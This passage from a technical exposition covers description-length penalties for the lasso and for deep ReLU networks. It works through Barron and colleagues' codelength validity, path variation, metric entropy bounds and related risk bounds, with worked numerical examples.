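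### A test for continuous penalties

Barron and colleagues solve this problem by comparing each function f with a nearby function g that Alice can encode. We measure the penalty in nats, so the criterion is −log p_f(y|x) + pen(f). Suppose there is a countable list of functions g whose code lengths ℓ(g) satisfy Kraft's inequality. The penalty passes the test if, for every f and every possible set of labels y, some g on the list has

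$$\ell(g)+\log\frac{p_f(y\mid x)}{p_g(y\mid x)}\;\le\;\mathrm{pen}(f).$$

The logarithm is the loss of fit, the number of extra nats Alice needs to encode the labels when she uses g instead of f. She knows the labels, so her choice of g can depend on them. The list can depend on the training inputs because Bob also has them.

Adding −log p_f(y|x) to both sides shows that the criterion at f is at least as large as the length of a two-part message that uses g. Alice can therefore train over continuous weights, round the result to a suitable g, and send a message no longer than the value of the criterion. Let M(y) be the minimum of the criterion for labels y. The test implies

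$$e^{-M(y)}\;\le\;\sum_g e^{-\ell(g)}\,p_g(y\mid x),$$

and integrating over all possible y gives at most 1 on the right. Kraft's inequality thus holds for the labels, although it has no meaning for the continuum of functions.

Chatterjee and Barron (2014), in *Information Theoretic validity of Penalized Likelihood*, call a penalty that passes this test "codelength valid". A "risk valid" penalty passes a similar test and comes with a guarantee about new data. In either case, the list does not have to cover the class at a fixed radius, and the code for f's neighbour can be longer when f is more complicated. Barron and colleagues compare this to rate–distortion theory, the part of information theory that trades message length against error.

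### Drawing features at random

Let $f(x)=\sum_j w_j h_j(x)$ be a weighted sum of d fixed features, each with absolute value at most 1. The features could be the inputs themselves, or hidden units whose input weights no longer change. Let V = Σ|w_j| be the total weight. To find a function g that is close to f and can be encoded, we draw k features independently, choosing feature j with probability |w_j|/V and giving it the sign of w_j. We then set g to V times the average of the k signed features.

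Each draw has expected value f(x) after multiplication by V, and its variance is at most V². The average of k draws therefore has expected value f(x) and variance at most V²/k. With Gaussian noise, the loss of fit is

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[(y_i-g(x_i))^2-(y_i-f(x_i))^2\Big].$$

If we substitute g = f + (g − f) and expand the first square, the cross term is zero on average, whatever the labels are, because g is an unbiased estimate of f. Only the variance remains, so the expected loss of fit is at most nV²/(2σ²k). At least one list of k features does no worse than this average, and we use that list to define g.

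Describing the list takes log(2d) nats per entry, since each entry is one of d features with one of two signs. The code length and the loss of fit add up to

$$k\log(2d)+\frac{nV^2}{2\sigma^2k},$$

which is smallest at $k=V\sqrt{n/(2\sigma^2\log(2d))}$, where it equals

$$\frac{V\sqrt{2n\log(2d)}}{\sigma}.$$

The penalty is proportional to the total weight V, with a multiplier that depends only on n, d and σ. For n = 10,000 and σ = 1, each unit of total weight adds 245 nats to the penalty with 10 features, 390 with 1,000 features, and 539 with a million. A weight of 0.01 among 10 features adds 2.4 nats.

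*Total Path Variation for Deep Nets with General Activation Functions* (2019) traces this kind of proof to Gilles Pisier and Bernard Maurey. Barron's approximation bound for m hidden units uses the same random draw, which here also determines the length of a message.

The same formula is the standard bound on the Gaussian width of the class of functions with total weight at most V. For any fixed noise values, a linear function of the weights is largest when all the weight is on one signed feature. The width is therefore the expected maximum of 2d Gaussian variables, each with variance at most nV². The argument behind Massart's lemma bounds this maximum by

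$$\frac{\log(2d)}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda nV^2}{2}$$

for any λ > 0. Dividing by σ and setting λ = 1/(kσ) gives exactly the sum of code length and loss of fit above. The minimum over λ is the minimum over k, so the penalty equals the bound on the width divided by σ. For this class, the statement by Barron and Klusowski that Gaussian complexity can serve as a penalty with a description-length interpretation is therefore true of the bound. The width itself can be much smaller. If all d features are copies of one another, with values ±1, it is V√(2n/π), or about 0.8V√n, for any d.

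### The cost of sending k and V

Bob also needs to know k and V to decode the list. To avoid sending V separately, Barron and colleagues fix each entry's contribution at a value δ that Bob can compute from n, d and σ. The total weight of g is then kδ, which Bob can compute once he knows k.

Chatterjee and Barron describe a code for this grid, in which every weight is a whole multiple of δ. There are at most (2d)^k grid points with total weight kδ. The code assigns k the probability 2^−(k+1) and shares it equally among these points, which gives

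$$\ell(g)=k\log(4d)+\log 2.$$

We can now round each weight of f at random to one of the two nearest multiples of δ, with probabilities that keep its expected value unchanged. The expected code length is (V/δ) log(4d) + log 2. The variance of each rounded weight is at most δ|w_j|, so the expected loss of fit is at most nδV/(2σ²). The best spacing is $\delta=\sigma\sqrt{2\log(4d)/n}$, and the penalty becomes

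$$\frac{V\sqrt{2n\log(4d)}}{\sigma}+\log 2.$$

Sending k and V changes 2d to 4d inside the logarithm, which increases the multiplier by 11% for 10 features and 4% for 1,000. A better code for k uses 2 log(1+k) + 0.5 nats. With 10 features and V = 10, k is about 409, so this code takes about 12.5 nats, compared with 268 for the increase from 2d to 4d. With this code, the penalty is no longer exactly proportional to V, so it does not correspond to the ordinary lasso.

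### The guarantee and the factor α

In Barron's grid code, a risk bound required a penalty of α times the code length, with α > 1. The corresponding test for a continuous penalty is

$$\alpha\,\ell(g)+\log\frac{p_f(y\mid x)}{p_g(y\mid x)}-n\big[d_\alpha(p^*,p_g)-d_\alpha(p^*,p_f)\big]\le\mathrm{pen}(f).$$

The bracket is the amount by which rounding moves the function away from the truth, as measured by the divergence in the Barron–Cover theorem. If it is positive, it reduces the penalty required. For Gaussian noise and fixed inputs, the expected value of n times the bracket is a fraction 1 − 1/α of the expected loss of fit, so only a fraction 1/α of that loss still counts. Each entry in the list costs α times as much, but the best grid is α times coarser and the list α times shorter. The two effects cancel, and the penalty is

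$$\frac{V\sqrt{2n\log(4d)}}{\sigma}+\alpha\log 2.$$

The constant α log 2 doesn't affect which f minimises the criterion. The same fitted function therefore satisfies the risk bound for every α > 1, so we can use whichever α gives the smallest bound. Suppose the true function has V = 1, with n = 10,000, d = 1,000 and σ = 1. The bound on the mean squared error at the training inputs is 0.163 for α = 2 and 0.092 for α = 10. With the grid code, however, the bound grows in proportion to α when α is large.

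The original proof by Barron and colleagues concerns probability densities whose logarithm is a combination of features, up to a normalising constant. They take α = 2 and obtain almost the same multiplier, √(2n log(4d+2)), with a constant of 4 log(4d+2). They also note that the risk bound favours functions with a smaller total weight than the true function until n is large compared with V² log d.

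Suppose the features are uncorrelated over the training inputs and each has a root mean square of 1. The criterion then moves each least-squares weight toward zero by δ, and sets it to zero if its absolute value is less than δ. With 1,000 features, 10,000 examples and σ = 1, δ is 0.041. The noise gives each least-squares weight a standard deviation of 0.01, so if the labels are pure noise, the criterion keeps none of the features in about 95% of samples. It also tends to remove real effects smaller than 0.041.

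The code is inefficient for large weights. With the same 1,000 features, a single weight of 5 takes about 2,040 nats, though Alice could name the feature and send its weight to adequate precision in far fewer. Chatterjee and Barron study a penalty on the number of nonzero weights whose main term is log n per weight, twice the traditional ½ log n. Their code allows weights of any size but assumes Bob already knows the first d examples. With lower-order terms included, their penalty for one nonzero weight among 1,000 is roughly 30 nats. The sum of the weights is the better measure for a function with many small weights. For 1,000 weights of 0.005, which also sum to 5, their penalty is about 17,000 nats, while the penalty on the sum is still 2,040.

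### Hidden units with trainable input weights

A hidden unit with different input weights is a different feature, so a network with one hidden layer draws on an infinite set of features. Barron and colleagues cover this set with a finite list at a precision of about 1/√n. If a unit has D input parameters, the list has about n^(D/2) members, and the logarithm of its size, (D/2) log n, replaces log(2d). The risk is then of order V√(D log n/n), the same rate as for Barron's grid. This bound is of no use when there are more inputs than examples.

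*Risk Bounds for High-dimensional Ridge Function Combinations Including Neural Networks* (Klusowski and Barron, 2016) reduces the dependence on the number of inputs, d, to a logarithm. It penalises V, now the sum of the absolute output weights, and requires the absolute input weights of each unit to sum to at most τ. One random draw selects m₁ units in proportion to their output weights. Within each selected unit, a second draw selects m₀ inputs in proportion to their input weights, and the average of these inputs replaces the weighted sum. The expected squared error of this replacement is at most τ²/m₀ for inputs in [−1, 1]. The message lists about m₀m₁ inputs, so its length is of order m₀m₁ log(d+1).

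The inner draw, unlike the outer one, makes a unit's output biased. It gives an unbiased estimate of the sum inside the unit, but the unit then applies a nonlinear function to that estimate. The bias is of order 1/m₀ for a smooth function and can be of order 1/√m₀ for one with a corner, such as the ReLU. Because of this bias, the cross term in the loss of fit no longer vanishes, and the loss grows in proportion to the bias rather than to its square.

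For smooth units, with the constants set to 1, the penalty per example must therefore cover

$$\frac{V^2}{m_1}+\frac{V^2}{m_0}+\frac{m_0m_1\log(d+1)}{n}.$$

The best choice is m₀ = m₁ = (V²n/log(d+1))^(1/3), which gives a penalty of order V^(4/3)(log(d+1)/n)^(1/3). For units with a corner, the penalty is of order V(log(d+1)/n)^(1/4). If the candidates are restricted to a finite list, the function f can itself be coded, and the exponents improve from 1/3 to 2/5 in the first case and from 1/4 to 1/3 for units with a corner. Klusowski and Barron quote a lower bound of order (log d/n)^(1/2) for networks of sine units when d is much larger than n, so these rates may not be the best possible.

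The gain over the grid is large when there are many inputs. For n = 10,000 and V = 1, ignoring constants again, the rate for smooth units is 0.09 with 1,000 inputs and 0.11 with a million, while √(d log n/n) is 0.96 and 30. Klusowski and Barron put the crossover near d = n^(1/3) for smooth units and near d = √n for units with a corner. For smaller d, another of their penalties gives an exponent slightly better than 1/2.

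Under each of these penalties, two networks with the same sum of output weights are penalised equally, even if one has 50 hidden units and the other a million. Both have a small codable neighbour. For V = 10, n = 10,000 and d = 1,000, the formula above gives a neighbour with about 52 units and 52 inputs per unit, counting repetitions.

However, the constants make the penalty too large for practical use. The main term of the penalty for units with a corner is 16V(log(d+1)/n)^(1/4), times factors for the noise, the range of the labels and τ. Even with these factors set to 1, it is 2.6 per unit of V for n = 10,000 and d = 1,000. If the labels lie in [−1, 1], predicting zero everywhere has an empirical risk of at most 1, so the criterion never selects a network with V above 0.39. Reducing the penalty to 0.1 per unit of V would take about 4.5 billion examples.

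When the noise is Gaussian, the penalty can be interpreted as a description length. Klusowski and Barron build it from a code that satisfies Kraft's inequality, and they multiply the code length by more than the 2σ² that the Gaussian code requires. They add the loss of fit, an allowance for the change in predictions on new inputs, and a correction for unusually large labels.

### Random inputs

The risk bound for the lasso above concerns errors at the training inputs, but a user usually cares about errors at new inputs. For new inputs, the divergence averages over inputs as well as labels, so the normalisation in the Barron–Cover proof works only if the list of functions g and their code lengths are the same for all training inputs. Kawakita and Takeuchi (2016) set out to remove this obstacle in *Minimum Description Length Principle in Supervised Learning with Application to Lasso*.

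Kawakita and Takeuchi consider Gaussian features, which have no upper bound. They multiply each |w_j| in the penalty by the root mean square of feature j in the sample, which is the same as rescaling every feature to the same size before running the lasso. But this penalty depends on the inputs, so if all the inputs in a sample were close to zero, the penalty would be close to zero for every set of weights, while the code length of g would stay the same. The penalty would fail the test on such a sample unless we added an infinite constant.

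The solution is to require the test only for typical samples, those in which the mean square of every feature is within a factor 1 ± ε of its expected value. A sample is atypical with probability at most 2d exp(−nε²/7). For n = 10,000 examples, d = 1,000 features and ε = 0.1, this bound is about 0.001. The number of features can exceed the number of examples, and the features can have any non-singular covariance matrix.

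The multiplier now depends on α. When ε is negligible, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{9-1/\alpha}{8/\alpha}}$$

times the multiplier for fixed inputs, which is 1.05 for α = 1.1, 1.46 for α = 2 and 3.3 for α = 10. With random inputs, the user can no longer raise α at no cost. Kawakita and Takeuchi also prove that the penalty passes the code-length test, so the main term of their bound is the excess length of a real message.

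Kawakita and Takeuchi state their guarantee in terms of the divergence, which is more lenient than squared error when errors are large. Their formulas imply that for Gaussian inputs and α = 2 the divergence is log(1 + MSE/(4σ²)), where MSE is the mean squared error on new inputs. For small errors this is close to MSE/(4σ²), but multiplying a large MSE by ten adds only about 2.3 to the divergence. The bound on the expected divergence also covers only typical samples. Kawakita and Takeuchi extend it to all samples for bounded measures of error, such as the squared Hellinger distance, but for relative entropy their bound becomes infinite, a limitation inherited from the Barron–Cover theorem. The result also does not cover hidden units, because the output of a ReLU is never negative and so cannot be Gaussian.

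### Finding the minimum

The sampling argument shows that a codable g exists near any given f, and Alice can easily find one by drawing several lists and keeping the best. It does not help her find the f that minimises the criterion. For fixed features, finding that f is a convex problem that standard lasso algorithms solve. The problem is no longer convex once the input weights of the units can vary, and Klusowski and Barron write that it is unclear why gradient descent succeeds in practice.

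Klusowski and Barron analyse a variant of Jones's greedy algorithm with a penalty on the total weight. Each step looks for a unit whose correlation with the current residuals is within a factor c of the largest possible, then adjusts the new unit's weight and rescales the old ones. After m steps, the criterion exceeds its value at any competing function with total weight V by at most order V²/m, provided that the competitor's penalty is computed for a total weight of cV. They recommend between √n and n steps, or 100 to 10,000 for n = 10,000. As in Jones's algorithm, each step requires a non-convex search for the new unit.

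The code is still valid if training doesn't find the minimum of the criterion. The test holds for every f, so the criterion's value at any trained network is at least the length of a message that Alice can send. The Barron–Cover proof also bounds the risk of whatever function training returns by that function's expected excess code length. If training stops t nats above the minimum, the bound rises by t/n. After gradient descent, a user can compute the criterion for the trained network but has no general way to compute t.

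## Barron and Klusowski's penalty for deep ReLU networks

The penalties in the previous section add up the output weights of a single hidden layer. In a deeper network, the effect of a weight depends on the weights before and after it. For example, doubling all the weights into a ReLU unit and halving all the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged, but usually changes the sum of its absolute weights.

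Barron and Klusowski therefore use the path variation V, the sum over all paths of the product of the absolute weights along each path. A path runs from one input through one unit in each hidden layer to the output. Rescaling a unit as above does not change V. They bound the complexity of all networks with path variation at most V, convert this into a bound on the risk and then into a bound on the metric entropy, and from that obtain a code and a penalty proportional to V.

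### Moving the weights to the inputs

Write φ(z) = max(z, 0) for the ReLU, and consider a small network with two hidden layers:

$$h_1=\phi(x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\phi(3x_2),\quad u_1=\phi(2h_1-h_2),\quad u_2=\phi(h_2),\quad f=u_1+2u_2.$$

We can compute V one layer at a time. The paths ending at $h_1$ contribute 1 + 1 = 2, and the single path ending at $h_2$ contributes 3. The totals are 2·2 + 1·3 = 7 for $u_1$ and 3 for $u_2$. The total for the output is V = 7 + 2·3 = 13.

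A ReLU satisfies φ(cz) = cφ(z) for every c > 0. We can therefore divide each unit's output by its own total and multiply the weights that leave the unit by the same number. If we also multiply the inputs by 13, the network becomes

$$f=\tfrac{7}{13}\,\phi\big(\tfrac47 h_1'-\tfrac37 h_2'\big)+\tfrac{6}{13}\,\phi(h_2'),\qquad h_1'=\phi\big(\tfrac12\cdot13x_1-\tfrac12\cdot13x_2\big),\quad h_2'=\phi(13x_2).$$

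Both versions give f = 2 at x = (1, 0). In the new version, the absolute weights into every unit sum to 1. The weights into $u_1$ change from 2 and 1 to 4/7 and 3/7, rather than to 2/3 and 1/3, because $h_2$'s share of the variation reaching $u_1$ is larger than its share of the original weight.

Barron and Klusowski prove that every ReLU network has such a form, with all inputs multiplied by V. They treat added constants as weights on an extra input that always equals 1, so paths from that input also count towards V.

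V limits how steep the function can be. In the normalised form, each unit takes a signed average of its inputs, and φ never increases the distance between two numbers. So if no input changes by more than δ, the output changes by at most Vδ.

Other bounds for deep networks multiply the norms of the weight matrices. One such norm is the largest sum of absolute weights into any unit of a layer. In the small network this product is 3·3·3 = 27, while V = 13. Nakhleh and Nowak note that the product is never smaller than V, and that some rescaling of a ReLU network makes the two equal. Without rescaling, the gap can be very large. *Total Path Variation for Deep Nets with General Activation Functions* considers a network with the same weight matrix in every layer. V then grows roughly like a power of the matrix's largest eigenvalue, while the product grows like a power of its norm. If the largest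 eigenvalue is 1, the norm is 1.5 and there are 20 layers, the product is about 3,300, but V need not grow at all.

### One doubling per layer

In normalised form, we can build the class of all networks with path variation at most V by adding one layer at a time. We start with the 2d functions ±Vx_j. To add a layer, we apply φ to the functions we have and take all signed averages of the results. The number of functions in an average is the width of the layer, and we place no limit on it.

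Barron and Klusowski track the exponential moment

$$M(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\exp\Big(\lambda\sum_{i=1}^n s_i f(x_i)\Big),$$

where the $s_i$ are random signs or standard normal numbers. Averaging does not increase M, because an average of several sums is at most the largest of them. Applying φ does not increase M either, because φ has slope at most 1 and φ(0) = 0; this follows from a known inequality for random signs and a similar one for Gaussian noise. Allowing either sign at most doubles M, because the larger of two exponentials is at most their sum and both have the same expected value.

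After L layers, M is at most $2^L$ times its value for the initial functions, which is at most $2d\,e^{\lambda^2V^2n/2}$. As in the proof of Massart's lemma, we take logarithms, divide by λ and choose the best λ. This gives

$$\mathrm{Rad}_n\le V\sqrt{\frac{2K}{n}},\qquad G_n\le V\sqrt{\frac{2K}{n}},\qquad K=L\log2+\log(2d).$$

The bound does not depend on the number of hidden units. It equals the bound for a weighted sum of $2^L d$ fixed features with total weight V, so adding a layer increases the bound as much as doubling the number of features in a lasso.

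The exponential moment makes this possible because it puts each layer's factor of 2 inside a logarithm. Ten layers then add only 6.9 to log(2d), which increases the bound by 38% when d = 1,000. If we bounded the complexity itself layer by layer, ten layers would multiply it by 1,024. Barron and Klusowski take the technique from Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, who applied it to Rademacher complexity with a product of matrix norms. They contribute the use of V and the extension to Gaussian complexity. For 10,000 examples and 1,000 inputs, the bound is 0.042V for two weight layers, 0.054V for ten and 0.124V for a hundred.

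The argument relies on the scaling property of the ReLU. Some activations lack this property, such as the GELU, a smooth variant of the ReLU. For these, Nakhleh and Nowak allow every rescaled version σ(st)/s of the activation σ and approximate this family by a finite list. This adds a logarithmic term to K for each layer. If the activation's slope exceeds 1 anywhere, as the GELU's does, the bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with depth, although its base is only slightly above 1.

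### The risk when V is known

Suppose the labels are $y_i=f^*(x_i)+e_i$, where the noise $e_i$ is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Suppose also that f* is a network with path variation at most V, that its values lie in [−B, B], and that $\hat f$ minimises the empirical risk over all such networks. Since f* is one of the candidates, the empirical risk of $\hat f$ is no larger than that of f*. Expanding the squares gives

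$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\hat f(x_i)-f^*(x_i)\big)^2\le\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n e_i\big(\hat f(x_i)-f^*(x_i)\big).$$

The expected value of the right-hand side is at most $2\sigma G_n$, so Gaussian complexity bounds the error at the training inputs. For new inputs, we compare old and fresh examples as in Bartlett and Mendelson's proof, which adds twice the Rademacher complexity of the functions (f − f*)². The difference f − f* lies between −2B and 2B, where the slope of the square is at most 4B, so the extra term is at most $8B\,\mathrm{Rad}_n$. Together these give Barron and Klusowski's bound,

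$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat f-f^*\|^2\le2V(\sigma+4B)\sqrt{\frac{2K}{n}},$$

where ‖·‖² is the mean squared difference on new inputs.

For V = B = σ = 1, three weight layers, 1,000 inputs and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.44. Predicting zero everywhere has an error of at most 1 here, so the bound is barely informative. It falls to 0.1 at about 194,000 examples. For V = 10 and 10,000 examples, the bound is 4.4, which exceeds 4, the largest possible mean squared difference between two functions with values in [−1, 1].

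This guarantee requires the user to know V in advance. A penalty that lets the data choose V must account for all values of V at once. One way to construct one is with a code, which requires a bound on the metric entropy.

### From a risk bound to metric entropy

Barron and Klusowski obtain the metric entropy from the general argument that if some method can learn every function in a class, the class cannot contain too many functions that are far apart.

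Take N functions in the class whose pairwise distances all exceed ε, and choose one at random. Someone who sees n examples of it estimates the function and then guesses the nearest of the N. A wrong guess means that the estimate was at least ε/2 from the truth, so the risk is at least ε²/4 times the probability of a wrong guess. Fano's inequality bounds this probability from below by

$$1-\frac{I+\log2}{\log N},$$

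where I is the mutual information, the number of nats that the examples carry about the choice of function.

To bound I, we can use any code for the labels that does not depend on the chosen function. I is at most the expected number of nats that such a code wastes, for the worst of the N functions, compared with a code based on the true function. Barron and Klusowski use a code that learns as it goes along. It predicts each label from a Gaussian centred on the estimate from the preceding examples, which Bob has already decoded. The expected waste on one label is the squared error of that estimate divided by 2σ². Let $r_n$ be a bound on the risk after n examples that holds for the entire class, and let $\bar r$ be the average of $r_0,\dots,r_{n-1}$. Then $I\le n\bar r/(2\sigma^2)$, and

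$$r_n\ge\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\Big(1-\frac{n\bar r/(2\sigma^2)+\log2}{\log N}\Big).$$

Setting ε² = 8r_n and solving for log N gives

$$\log N\le\frac{n\bar r}{\sigma^2}+2\log2.$$

Earlier proofs of this type used a fixed Gaussian distribution as the reference, which replaces $\bar r$ with the usually much larger squared radius or diameter of the class.

For deep networks, $r_n=c/\sqrt n$ with $c=2V(\sigma+4B)\sqrt{2K}$. The average $\bar r$ is then at most $2r_n$, and ε² = 8r_n means that √n = 8c/ε². Substituting both gives log N ≤ 16c²/(σ²ε²) + 2 log 2. The number of functions in a packing has nothing to do with noise or examples, so we are free to choose σ. As σ grows, c²/σ² approaches 8V²K, which leaves

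$$\log N(\varepsilon)\le\frac{128\,V^2K}{\varepsilon^2}+2\log2.$$

Barron and Klusowski state this result up to a constant. Following the constants through their proof gives a value of 128. For V = 1, ε = 0.1, three weight layers and 1,000 inputs, the bound is about 124,000 nats.

The inequality $G_n\ge0.34\,\varepsilon\sqrt{\log N/n}$ from the first section gives the same formula with about 17 in place of 128, for distances measured at the training inputs. The argument through risk requires only a risk bound that holds for the entire class, however it was proved, and it also covers distances averaged over the input distribution.

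*Total Path Variation for Deep Nets with General Activation Functions* describes an earlier proof by the same pair that constructs the cover explicitly. The proof draws M whole paths at random, in proportion to their weights, and builds from them a network with at most LM nonzero weights. This entropy bound grows with L³ instead of L, contains the logarithm of the width, and uses a different sum of path weights that also includes parts of the network. But Alice could write down a member of that cover, whereas the proof through Fano's inequality shows only that no large packing exists. A largest packing is also a cover, but finding it would mean adding networks one at a time until no network is more than ε from all those on the list.

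### The distance must be fixed

Nakhleh and Nowak point out that a small Rademacher complexity cannot always be converted into a small metric entropy. They construct classes of steep, narrow bumps with small Rademacher complexity and arbitrarily large metric entropy. They conclude that whether the conversion is possible depends on the class and on the norm used to measure distance.

The entropy of a class depends on the norm used to measure distance, as a simple example shows. Divide the interval [0, 1] into a million equal pieces, and take the class of a million triangular bumps of height 1, one on each piece. Among 100 random inputs, probably no two fall in the same piece, so each bump is nonzero on at most one input. The Rademacher complexity is therefore at most about 0.01, and it stays there with a billion bumps. If distance means the largest difference at any input, all bumps are at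 distance 1 from one another, so the entropy is log 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8 nats for small ε and grows without limit as we add bumps. If distance means the root mean square difference under the uniform distribution, every bump is within 0.001 of the zero function, so a single ball of that radius covers the class.

We therefore have to fix the norm before we compare the two measures, and squared error determines which norm to use. The loss of fit from replacing f by g depends only on their values at the training inputs, so a code for the labels needs a cover in root mean square distance at those inputs. For the risk on new inputs, the corresponding distance averages over the distribution of inputs. Barron and Klusowski's bound applies to both distances. It does not apply to the largest difference between f and g, but Nakhleh and Nowak show that using that distance adds a factor of order d² log²(1/ε).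 Networks with small V also cannot produce the bumps in the example, because each bump has a slope of 2 million and V is at least as large as the slope.

The exponent 2 in the bound is nearly the best possible when the number of inputs d is large. Nakhleh and Nowak prove a lower bound of order $\varepsilon^{-2d/(d+3)}$ for V = 1 at every depth, with a constant that depends on d. The exponent in their bound is 1.54 for d = 10 and 1.994 for d = 1,000.

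For networks with one hidden layer, the upper bound can also be smaller. *Learning with Norm Constrained, Over-parameterized, Two-layer Neural Networks* proves a bound of order $d\,\varepsilon^{-2d/(d+2)}$ for V = 1 and at least five inputs. The published journal version had a factor of 6,144d⁵ in place of a constant times d. Even ignoring constants, the new bound is smaller than (log d)/ε² only when ε is below about 0.012 for d = 10, or below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ for d = 1,000. The new bound improves the rate of the risk from $n^{-1/2}$ to $n^{-(d+2)/(2d+2)}$, which is $n^{-0.545}$ for ten inputs and $n^{-0.5005}$ for a thousand.

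### From the cover to a code

Alice can name a member of a cover in as many nats as the metric entropy. Suppose she wants to send a network with path variation at most v. With a cover of radius ε, the code length is about 128v²K/ε². If the labels really come from that network, using its neighbour on the list costs another nε²/(2σ²) nats on average. The sum is smallest at

$$\varepsilon^2=16\,v\sigma\sqrt{K/n},$$

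where both parts equal $8v\sqrt{nK}/\sigma$. The code length is now proportional to v. Multiplying it by 2σ²/n turns it into a penalty on the empirical risk,

$$\mathrm{pen}_n=\lambda v,\qquad\lambda=16\,\sigma\sqrt{K/n}.$$

To allow every value of V, Alice makes one list for each whole number v and first sends v, which takes a few nats. The code lengths together satisfy Kraft's inequality, so the criterion is the length of a message that Bob can decode.

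The radius has to grow with v. With a single radius for all networks, the code length would grow like v², and a penalty proportional to v would fall below it for large v. Barron and Klusowski describe their estimator as a search over a finite cover with one radius $\varepsilon_n$, for networks of every path variation V. No such finite cover exists, because networks can oscillate faster as V grows and remain far from one another. Their description makes sense if we read the cover as a list with finitely many networks for each bound on V.

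They state the following bound for this estimator:

$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat f-f^*\|^2\le\inf_f\Big\{\|f-f^*\|^2+\lambda_nV(f)\Big\},\qquad\lambda_n\text{ of order }\sqrt{\frac{L+\log d}{n}}.$$

Here V(f) is the smallest path variation among all networks that compute f, and f* does not have to be a network. Barron and Klusowski do not prove this bound, but write that "it can be shown" from the entropy bound and the techniques in their 2016 paper on networks with one hidden layer. In their follow-up paper, the general theorem of this type, which they credit to earlier work by Barron and others, multiplies the right-hand side by a constant larger than 1.

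For Gaussian noise and errors at the training inputs, the Barron–Cover theorem is enough to prove a weaker version. We use the lists above with α = 2, so that the penalty is twice the code length. For any network f with path variation at most v, some g on the list is within ε of f, so its mean squared error is at most twice that of f plus 2ε². Inserting this into the theorem gives

$$\mathbb E\,\mathrm{MSE}(\hat f)\le4\,\mathrm{MSE}(f)+128\,\sigma v\sqrt{K/n},$$

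plus a small term for sending v. The rate agrees with the claim. The approximation error has a factor of 4 instead of 1, and the other constant is far too large for moderate samples. With v = σ = 1, three weight layers, 1,000 inputs and 10,000 examples, the second term is about 4. The risk bound for known V was 0.44.

The code is also long. In the same example, the code length and the loss of fit add up to about 5,000 nats per unit of V, compared with 390 for a lasso with 1,000 fixed features. Most of the difference comes from the constant 128. The next section describes a more direct route from Gaussian width to a code that avoids this constant.

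The lasso criterion allowed Alice to train continuous weights and round them afterwards, but here the estimator must search a list. The lasso proof relies on a random g that equals f on average, and the nearest member of a cover does not have this property. If f fits the labels badly, replacing it with a neighbour at distance ε can increase the error by an amount proportional to nε instead of nε². A criterion restricted to the list avoids this problem because it involves no rounding. But the list for v = 1 in the example has about exp(2,500) members, too many to search.

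### The same penalty with continuous weights

E, Ma and Wu (2018), in *A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Two-layer Neural Networks*, prove a risk bound for a criterion that needs no list. Their networks have one hidden layer of m ReLU units, and the penalty is λ times the path variation $\sum_k|c_k|\sum_j|a_{kj}|$, with

$$\lambda\ge4\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2d)}{n}}.$$

The empirical risk is half the mean squared error, the target takes values between 0 and 1, and they clip the network's output to the same range. If the labels have no noise, the risk is, with high probability and up to a constant factor, at most

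$$\frac{\gamma^2}{m}+\lambda\gamma+\frac{\gamma+\sqrt{\log(n/\delta)}}{\sqrt n}.$$

Here γ measures the size of the output weights needed to write the target as an average of infinitely many ReLU units. If γ is below 1, it is replaced by 1 in the last two terms. Label noise adds a factor of log n to the rate.

Only the term γ²/m depends on the width, and it shrinks as the network grows. At m = √n it is as small as the remaining terms. With 10,000 examples, about 100 units therefore suffice up to constants, and the guarantee is no worse with a million. But Barron's 1994 bound gives no useful guarantee once m exceeds n/d. In the proof, a random sample of m units approximates the target with path variation at most 2γ for any m, so adding units improves the approximation without raising the penalty.

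E and colleagues call the bound "a priori" because it depends on the target and not on the trained network. Many other bounds depend on the norms of the trained weights. E and colleagues cite calculations for real networks with one hidden layer in which the best of these bounds was of order 100,000, although an error rate cannot exceed 1.

For 10,000 examples and 1,000 inputs, the smallest permitted λ is 0.156. Predicting zero has an empirical risk of at most 0.5 when the labels lie between 0 and 1, so the criterion never selects a network with V above 0.5/0.156, or about 3.2. This limit is still restrictive, but it is looser than the limit of 0.39 for Klusowski and Barron's penalty on units with a corner. E and colleagues prove the bound with Rademacher complexity and do not consider whether the penalty is a code length.

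Their theorem applies to the global minimum of the criterion, which is hard to find for a ReLU network. For networks with at least n + 1 hidden units, *Learning with Norm Constrained, Over-parameterized, Two-layer Neural Networks* uses a convex problem with the same solution. This problem has a block of variables for each way a hyperplane through the origin can divide the training inputs. For 1,000 examples with ten linearly independent inputs, the upper bound on the number of divisions is about 4 × 10²⁵.

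The journal version of that paper includes two small experiments that solve such a convex problem and compare it with a kernel method, the neural tangent kernel. When the target was a single ReLU unit with three inputs, the errors of both methods fell at the same rate. On a breast cancer data set with 569 patients and 30 inputs, the path penalty gave a much lower test error, but the computation was slow and unstable. Both experiments used λ = 10⁻⁸, whereas E and colleagues' formula requires λ of at least 0.66 for 300 examples and 30 inputs. The experiments therefore tested networks that fit the labels almost perfectly with the smallest possible V, and they provide little evidence about how well a penalty of the theoretical size balances fit against complexity.

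### Width, depth and V

Like the penalties in the previous section, a penalty λV does not depend on the number of hidden units, so minimising the criterion selects V.

Nakhleh and Nowak prove, however, that the empirical loss plus a multiple of the smallest path variation always has a minimiser with at most $n^{L-\ell}$ units in the ℓ-th hidden layer, counted from the inputs. With 10,000 examples, this allows up to 10,000 units in a network with one hidden layer, and 100 million in the lower layer of a network with two. They do not know whether these bounds can be reduced. They also explain that the path penalty makes the weights into each unit sparse but does not necessarily remove entire units, so it cannot be relied on to produce a small network. Penalties that group the weights of a unit together remove units more effectively, and the corresponding theorems give smaller widths.

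The penalty grows slowly with depth. Per unit of V, it is proportional to √K, which with 1,000 inputs is 4% larger for three weight layers than for two, and 27% larger for ten. If a ten-layer and a two-layer network fit equally well, the ten-layer network therefore has the lower criterion value when its V is more than 21% smaller.

How much extra layers can reduce V depends on the function. For example, two hidden layers can represent a pyramid whose height falls in proportion to the ℓ1 distance from its centre until it reaches zero, with finite path variation. With more than one input, a single hidden layer cannot do this, even with infinitely many units. For functions of a single input, Nakhleh and Nowak prove that depth can reduce V by at most a constant factor, however many layers we add.

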